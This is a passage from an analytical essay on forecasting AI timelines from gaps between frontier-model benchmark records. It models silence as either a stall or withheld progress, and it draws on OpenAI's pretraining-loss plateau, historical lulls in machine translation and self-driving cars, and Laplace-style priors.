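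This was a real stall in the sense that matters most to people who believe in pretraining, and it lasted far longer than any gap between records. Yet the ECI record rose by 29 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro. An employee who saw these figures at the end of 2024 would have had better evidence of a stall than any outsider, but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about timelines. In 2025, Greenblatt correctly guessed that GPT-5 did not use a much better base model. He took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining, but within about six months OpenAI was releasing models with better pretraining.

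### Why the loss began to fall

One explanation is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote to Pachocki's essay attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The dates support this account of how the fall began, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and so must have made the main design choices for that model in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI could still be responsible for more of the progress since then.

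If research and computing power built up for years and then took effect together, the flat years and the steep months are part of one process. The average fall in loss over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, might then predict future progress better than the slope of either period. GPT-4.5 fits this account well. OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in early 2025 by training a very large model, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for it. The same loss became practical in GPT-5.5. On this view, the fall could slow again once the built-up gains are used up, and that would mean only that progress was returning to its usual pace.

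The growth of reasoning training explains the ECI well but the loss poorly. The post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that METR's trend sped up because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks until it used about as much computing power as pretraining. That could happen only once, and it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. If laboratories made this expansion at different times, their one-time gains could look like a lasting acceleration of the frontier. But Mint's *Explained*, citing Pachocki's essay, notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, so it can't account for what happened to OpenAI's loss in 2026.

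Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to guess, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A model that scored 0.91 after the change would then be noticeably better than GPT-4, but the chart would show no improvement.

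That could explain part of the plateau, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Newer models might instead have an unfair advantage on OpenAI's code, for instance because they trained on similar code from the company. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this, since its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics. But Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI, so its result is less independent than one from Google or Anthropic would be.

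The backlog is the best-supported explanation for the start of the fall, and AI assistance is a plausible reason for some of what followed. But the curve and its bend are based on only 13 models, all from one company. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that METR's full report on Anthropic contains similar figures, but redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether Anthropic's loss bent at the same time.

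The loss is also an imperfect measure of what people want from AI. GPT-6.2 Astra continued the fall in loss, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent and in many ways less useful, and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code, either. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. As the loss approaches the minimum, the line will flatten, and someone will probably call that a lull too, even if each small reduction brings a larger leap in ability.

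### Four slow patches in one boom

Only one of the four episodes was a lull on the public index:

| Episode | Period | Rise in the ECI record | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record after GPT-4 | March 2023 to March 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reports of a wall | June to December 2024 | 12.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5 and longer forecasts | December 2024 to December 2025 | 12.4 | 13 |
| Flat pretraining at OpenAI | March 2023 to December 2025 | 28.9 | 11 |

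In the second and third cases, people reacted to news of a disappointing unreleased model, or to a famous name that fell short of their expectations, rather than to the best available score. These cases are good evidence that the public mood is a poor measure of progress, but a forecaster can learn little from them about what happens after a real quiet period. The only example of that is the year after GPT-4, when OpenAI had a larger lead than any company has had since.

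The four lulls are not independent either. The plateau in OpenAI's pretraining contains the other three, and the same few companies, investors and chips were involved in all of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a few cases, shows how much this matters. If all n past lulls ended without a long delay, the rule gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of bringing a long delay. That is 17% if the four count as independent cases and 33% if they amount to only one.

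Even 33% may be too low, because the sample comes from a boom that is still going on, and almost all the lulls in such a sample will be ones that ended. If the 2023 lull had lasted, there would have been no reports of a wall in 2024 and no disappointment over GPT-5. Lulls that lasted can be found in the history of earlier technologies.

### Machine translation and self-driving cars

In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Some of them expected to solve the problem within three to five years, and the US government funded a decade of further work. In November 1966 an official committee, ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful systems.

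The 1966 ALPAC report was broadly right about machine translation. Someone who lengthened their timelines by thirty years when it came out would have forecast well. A few organisations used machine translation in the 1970s, but the general public had no free service until AltaVista's Babel Fish in 1997, and Google began moving its service to neural networks in 2016.

The report also contributed to the delay, because American funding for the field collapsed after it. Nobody can say exactly how much of the thirty years was due to the lack of money. The difficulty of the problem probably accounts for most of it, since the methods that eventually worked needed amounts of text and computing power that did not exist in the 1960s.

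Self-driving cars are a milder case. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars. It began offering the general public rides without safety drivers in October 2020, and only in that area. In 2010 Lee and a friend made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles, which Lee won when it came due in March 2026. The missed 2017 deadline was a sound reason to expect self-driving cars to spread slowly, over a period of years.

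In both fields the demonstrations were real, but the technology wasn't yet reliable in ordinary conditions. Some of the pessimists of 2025 had the same worry about AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Wiblin quotes, thought models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. This kind of lull might never appear in the record gaps, because new models would keep beating old ones on benchmarks while businesses waited for one they could leave unsupervised. The slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks is the closest thing to it in the current data.

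The recent lulls also differ from the one that ALPAC described because companies kept spending more through 2023, 2024 and 2025. When one method stopped producing gains, they could afford to scale another. Wiblin expects spending growth to become harder to sustain between 2028 and 2032. Until then the industry can grow by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. But at current growth rates AI will be using a huge fraction of the world's supply by 2032, and the next step up might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or more to train. If progress pauses then and investors refuse to pay for that step, the 1966 lull will be a better precedent than the 2024 one.

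## How much a silence should move a forecast

A silence can be an ordinary gap that happens to be long, or it can come from an interruption, meaning a stall or withholding that keeps new records from the public. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that an interruption caused it. This should lengthen forecast timelines only if interruptions are more likely when timelines are long.

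Let G(t) be the chance that an ordinary gap lasts more than t days, and let q be the chance, under a given hypothesis, that an interruption is under way. (This q is unrelated to the one in Dye's formula.) During an interruption silence is certain, and otherwise it has chance G(t), so

$$P(\text{silence of } t) = q + (1-q)\,G(t)$$

Writing $q_l$ for the value under long timelines and $q_s$ for the value under short ones, the Bayes factor is

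$$B(t) = \frac{q_l + (1-q_l)\,G(t)}{q_s + (1-q_s)\,G(t)}$$

### Why the factor stops rising

On day zero G is 1, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1 and so is B. As the days pass, G shrinks towards zero and only the q terms are left:

$$B(t) \to \frac{q_l}{q_s}$$

B can't exceed that ratio, however long the silence lasts. If the two q values are equal, B is 1 for a silence of any length, so the silence shouldn't change the forecast.

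Suppose that q is 0.20 under long timelines and 0.08 under short ones, and that ordinary gaps are exponential with a mean of 51 days. A reader who starts at even odds then gets these results:

| Days of silence | Chance if timelines are long | Chance if timelines are short | B | Probability of short timelines | Probability of an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64% | 59% | 1.1 | 48% | 23% |
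| 100 | 31% | 21% | 1.5 | 40% | 54% |
| 120 | 28% | 17% | 1.6 | 38% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 10% | 2.2 | 31% | 89% |
| No end | 20% | 8% | 2.5 | 29% | 100% |

After 200 days, the reader can be fairly sure that something has interrupted the flow of records, but still gives short timelines an almost one-in-three chance. Waiting longer would only make the reader more certain of the interruption.

The two-rate formula had no such ceiling, because it assumed that records come more slowly under long timelines even in normal times. Here both hypotheses predict the same ordinary gaps and differ only in what they predict about interruptions. The ceiling also assumes that interruptions last equally long under both. If the median interruption lasted one year under short timelines and three years under long ones, two years of silence would add a further factor of 2.5. After only a few months, the added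 factor would be small.

Medical statisticians use the same equation for patients after cancer treatment. Some patients are cured and the rest relapse, so the curve showing the share of patients without a relapse falls and then levels off at the cured fraction. As Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) explain in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, the curve can look flat before the relapses have ended. A study that stops at that point counts some patients as cured who would have relapsed later.

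One of their criteria is to follow patients until only a small, chosen share of those who aren't cured would still be free of relapse. The equivalent for a lull is to wait until G falls to, say, 5%, which takes 153 days with exponential gaps or about 100 with the more regular gamma distribution. A forecaster who announces an interruption after 60 days makes the same mistake as the study that stopped too early.

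### When a record ends the silence

Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August 2026 that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", and compared the moment to a caution flag in a motor race. By then, Claude Fable 5 had held the ECI record for 71 days. The formula gives a B of about 1.3 for that gap, which would have moved a reader from even odds to a 44% probability of short timelines.

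GPT-6 Astra set a new record 15 days later. A gap that ends on a particular day has a probability proportional to (1 − q), and the rest of the expression is the same under both hypotheses. The factor for the finished gap is therefore

$$\frac{1-q_l}{1-q_s} = \frac{0.80}{0.92} = 0.87,$$

whatever its length. The record cancels everything the silence had added and leaves short timelines at 53%, slightly above where they started. Some of the silence's effect would survive if the gap included an interruption that had since ended, such as OpenAI's training pause that summer.

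### From a factor to a date

A change from 50% to 38% doesn't say when to expect transformative AI. To get a date, the forecaster has to say what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose that arrival times are exponential under both, with a median of 3 years under short timelines and 20 under long ones. The median wait T for the two together is the solution of

$$P(\text{short}\mid S)\,2^{-T/3} + P(\text{long}\mid S)\,2^{-T/20} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

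| Days of silence | Median wait in years | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 42% |
| 30 | 7.1 | 41% |
| 100 | 8.6 | 37% |
| 120 | 9.1 | 36% |
| 200 | 10.7 | 32% |
| No end | 11.5 | 31% |

These waits leave out the effect of time passing without an arrival. Four months of silence adds 2.3 years to the median, which looks large for modest evidence, but most of that increase comes from assuming a 20-year median under long timelines. If that median were 12 years, the same silence would move the combined median from 5.6 to 6.8 years, and if it were 40 years, from 8.6 to 14.3. The chance of arrival within five years would fall by 5 points with the 12-year median and by 7 with the 40-year one. This drop is the steadier number to report because it depends much less on the assumed median.

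Leaving out intermediate timelines also exaggerates the shift. If we add a third hypothesis with a median of 8 years and a q of 0.12, and give all three equal prior probability, four months of silence moves the combined median from 7.2 to 8.6 years, a shift of 1.4 years instead of 2.3.

When Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast after GPT-5, his odds against full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 rose by a factor of 1.9. In this model, a change that large would take about 150 days of complete silence, and the two-hypothesis formula would add three years to the median. Greenblatt's chance of automation by the start of 2033 fell only slightly below 50%, so his median probably moved by only about a year. According to Redwood Research, he even saw a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, because 2025 had made him more confident that a fairly fast trend would continue. A model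 with only two hypotheses can't represent that kind of evidence.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one assumption at a time, for a reader at even odds after 120 days of silence, gives:

| Assumption | B | Highest B | Probability of short timelines | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.6 | 2.5 | 38% | 9.1 |
| q under long timelines 0.40 | 2.7 | 5 | 27% | 12.0 |
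| q under long timelines 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 47% | 7.2 |
| q under short timelines 0.04 | 2.1 | 5 | 32% | 10.5 |
| q under short timelines 0.16 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 46% | 7.3 |
| Both q values halved | 1.4 | 2.5 | 41% | 8.3 |
| Mean gap 67 days | 1.4 | 2.5 | 41% | 8.4 |
| Gamma gaps, shape 4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 31% | 10.9 |
| Mean gap 100 days under long timelines only | 2.6 | 3.1 | 28% | 11.8 |

The ratio of the q values affects B most. Doubling or halving one q value moves the median by one to three years. The length and regularity of ordinary gaps mostly affect how soon B approaches its ceiling. In the last row, B peaks after about 200 days and then falls back towards 2.5, because a silence that long is unlikely even at the slower rate of records.

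The shift also depends on the reader's starting odds. With B at 1.6, someone who began at 70% on short timelines adds about one year to the median, while someone who began at 30% adds 2.7 years.

The q values are also the hardest inputs to estimate. If the chance of an interruption under long timelines were 0.20 in every gap, there would be about a 1% chance that none of the 19 gaps from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6.2 Astra contained one. With a q of 0.08, that chance would be 21%. None of those gaps lasted longer than 104 days, and most were far too short to contain a serious interruption. Even counting GPT-4's year at the top as an interruption gives a rate of 1 gap in 20, or 5%.

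Values of 0.20 and 0.08 are therefore too high for a gap picked at random. They suit a gap that the forecaster already had reason to worry about, for instance because investors had just refused to fund larger models. For an ordinary gap, half those values would be more reasonable, though perhaps still too high.

### Splitting q into its causes

Each q combines two chances with different implications. Suppose that the 0.20 under long timelines consists of 0.15 for a stall and 0.05 for withholding, and the 0.08 under short timelines of 0.03 and 0.05, leaving aside cases where both happen at once. After a silence so long that chance can't explain it, learning the cause would have these effects:

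| What the reader learns | B | Probability of short timelines | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.5 | 29% | 11.5 |
| It is a stall | 5 | 17% | 15.0 |
| It is withholding | 1 | 50% | 6.8 |

The forecast varies by more than eight years depending on the cause of the silence, while extending the silence from 200 days to forever adds less than one year. After about six months, a forecaster's time is better spent looking for traces of hidden progress than counting days. With the probabilities assumed earlier for such traces, finding none raises the ceiling from 2.5 to about 3.5, and finding a clear one lowers it to 1.6.

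Anything that makes withholding more common under both hypotheses weakens the evidence from silence. If a new rule or shared safety problem added 0.10 to each q, the ceiling would drop from 2.5 to 1.7. One plausible rule would make American laboratories hold finished models for longer safety tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that such a rule wouldn't slow capability growth, and that regulation seems to be moving toward one.

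Chinese developers probably couldn't end the resulting silence soon. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind the American frontier, and estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American models closely. At 14 ECI points a year, even the smaller gap is seven or eight points. Longer holds would also leave them fewer new models to learn from.

Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and may delay it further. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the training delay.

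A forecaster who knows about a hold should include it in G, because it changes the expected length of an ordinary gap. Anthropic set 4 of the 20 records since February 2024, counting Fable 5.2. Without Anthropic, the mean gap would grow from 51 days to at most 64, since rivals' models would take some of the records it would have set. A 120-day silence would then have a B of about 1.5 instead of 1.6.

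The pretraining delay will make Anthropic's next model at least six weeks late, unless the company makes up the time afterwards. The delay would cause a gap in public records months later, which the forecaster shouldn't read as a sign of difficulty.

### When time passes and nothing arrives

Timelines also lengthen, regardless of record gaps, because another four months have passed without transformative AI. With the medians of 3 and 20 years, the chance of no arrival in 120 days is 93% under short timelines and 99% under long ones, a Bayes factor of 1.07 favoring long timelines. The median wait rises from 6.8 to 7.0 years, and because that wait now starts four months later, the median date moves back by about seven months.

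Someone who expects arrival in a particular year faces a harder test. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that the intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027 after all. Suppose one forecaster gives that year a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, about the same as for 200 days of silence in the first table.

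People often find it odd that the chance of arrival overall can fall while the chance of arrival soon rises. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, illustrate this with a tourist at a bus stop late in the evening. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs, and if it does, it is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute intervals. For n intervals and a starting chance $L_0$, the chance that the bus will come at all after i empty intervals is

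$$L_i = \frac{(n-i)\,L_0}{n - i\,L_0}$$

After 15 minutes, the chance the bus will come has fallen from 60% to 43%, but the chance it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%. The same numbers apply to a forecaster who gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within six years, spread evenly. After three years without it, the forecaster should think AI less likely to arrive by the deadline but more likely to arrive in the coming year.

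Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, measures the effect of time without using any evidence about how good current AI is. He treats each year since 1956, when the field began, as an attempt at AGI with an unknown but constant chance of success. If the first attempt had a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next one is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. With N at 100 and v at 1, a hundred failures halve the chance from 1/100 to 1/200. With v at 10, they lower it only to 1/110, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows. Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and v = 1. With those values, the annual chance is 1/370 after 70 failed years, and one more failed year lowers it to 1/371.

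Under this method, a few quiet months hardly matter. Davidson concluded that past failure mainly counts against confidence in very short timelines. If two rules start with equal weight, and one gives a 1/10 chance of success in the first year while the other gives 1/100, the failures up to 2020 reduce the more optimistic rule's weight to 17%.

His overall estimate of AGI by 2036, which also counts growth in researchers and computing power as attempts, was 8.0%. It drops to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. Most of that drop comes from having five fewer years left, rather than from learning that AGI is hard. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 8% over 16 years would leave about 5.6% for the last 11.

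The choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary, and in Laplace's original rule it affects the answer. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for a decade. Counting the decade as one trial gives a chance of 2/3 that the next decade is quiet too, but counting it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove the problem by treating time as continuous. If an event has never happened in T years of watching, the chance that it also doesn't happen in the next t years is

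$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

For AGI, with T at 70 years, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. After four more months without AGI, it falls to 12.45%. A forecaster who thinks earlier AI research was too different to count, and so starts the clock in 2020, has a T of about 7 and gets 59%, which falls to 58% after the same four months. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, so the 59% deserves little trust.

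Their rule works better for events that have happened many times. If a record of length $T$ begins with the first of $S$ events, the chance of no event in the next $t$ is $(1+t/T)^{-S}$. The 20 ECI records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6.2 Astra span 992 days, so the chance of a 120-day silence is 10%, the same as under the exponential distribution.

### Counting a silence only once

A forecaster can multiply the factors for the silence and for the passage of time, provided that G and q describe a world in which transformative AI has not yet arrived. For 120 days the product is 1.65 × 1.07, or 1.76. The median wait becomes 9.5 years and the median date moves three years later. A forecaster who set the q values partly because "it has been years and nothing has happened" has already counted the passage of time and should leave out that factor. Similarly, Davidson says the starting weights on his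 competing rules should ignore the failures that will later update them.

Monthly reviews make it easy to count the same days repeatedly. The factors for 30, 60, 90 and 120 days are 1.09, 1.23, 1.42 and 1.65, and each covers the whole silence so far. Multiplying last month's odds by the new factor every month gives a combined factor of 3.1 after four months, which is above the ceiling of 2.5. The fourth month should contribute only 1.65/1.42, or 1.16. The safest method is to keep the original odds on file and multiply them once by the current factor.

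### A procedure to write down in advance

Steve Newman's essay on indicators is a good model for recording expectations before the evidence arrives. At the start of 2025 he listed signs of fast progress towards AGI, such as wide use of AI agents and continued growth in data centre spending. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026. He also admits that the most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, might not be visible outside the labs.

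For a quiet period, the forecaster can do the following on the day a record is set:

1. *Choose the index and the expected gap.* Say whether narrow wins count as records, and adjust the gap for anything already known. After November 2026 both the size of the last jump and Anthropic's hold point to a gap longer than 51 days, and 65 to 70 would be reasonable.
2. *Write down both q values, split into stall and withholding.* Give a reason for any difference between the hypotheses. Without one, set the q values equal and don't update on the silence.
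3. *Record the starting odds and what each hypothesis predicts.* Include the chance of arrival within five years as well as the median.
4. *Set review dates.* Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 100 days of silence would end on 25 February 2027 and 200 days on 5 June. Between reviews, leave the forecast alone unless a record appears or a developer announces a hold.
5. *List the signs that would separate a stall from withholding, and where to find them.* They should include at least one measure that companies can publish without releasing a model.

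According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published its base-model perplexity and called on other laboratories to do the same. If perplexity kept falling during a lull in releases, a stall in pretraining would be an unlikely cause.

OpenAI's figures on how often agents complete real research tasks could serve the same purpose. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data of that detail and quality, so a forecaster would need another source for Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but the access depends on company policy. The forecaster should note now which of these sources exist, so that if one disappears during the silence, that counts as evidence too.
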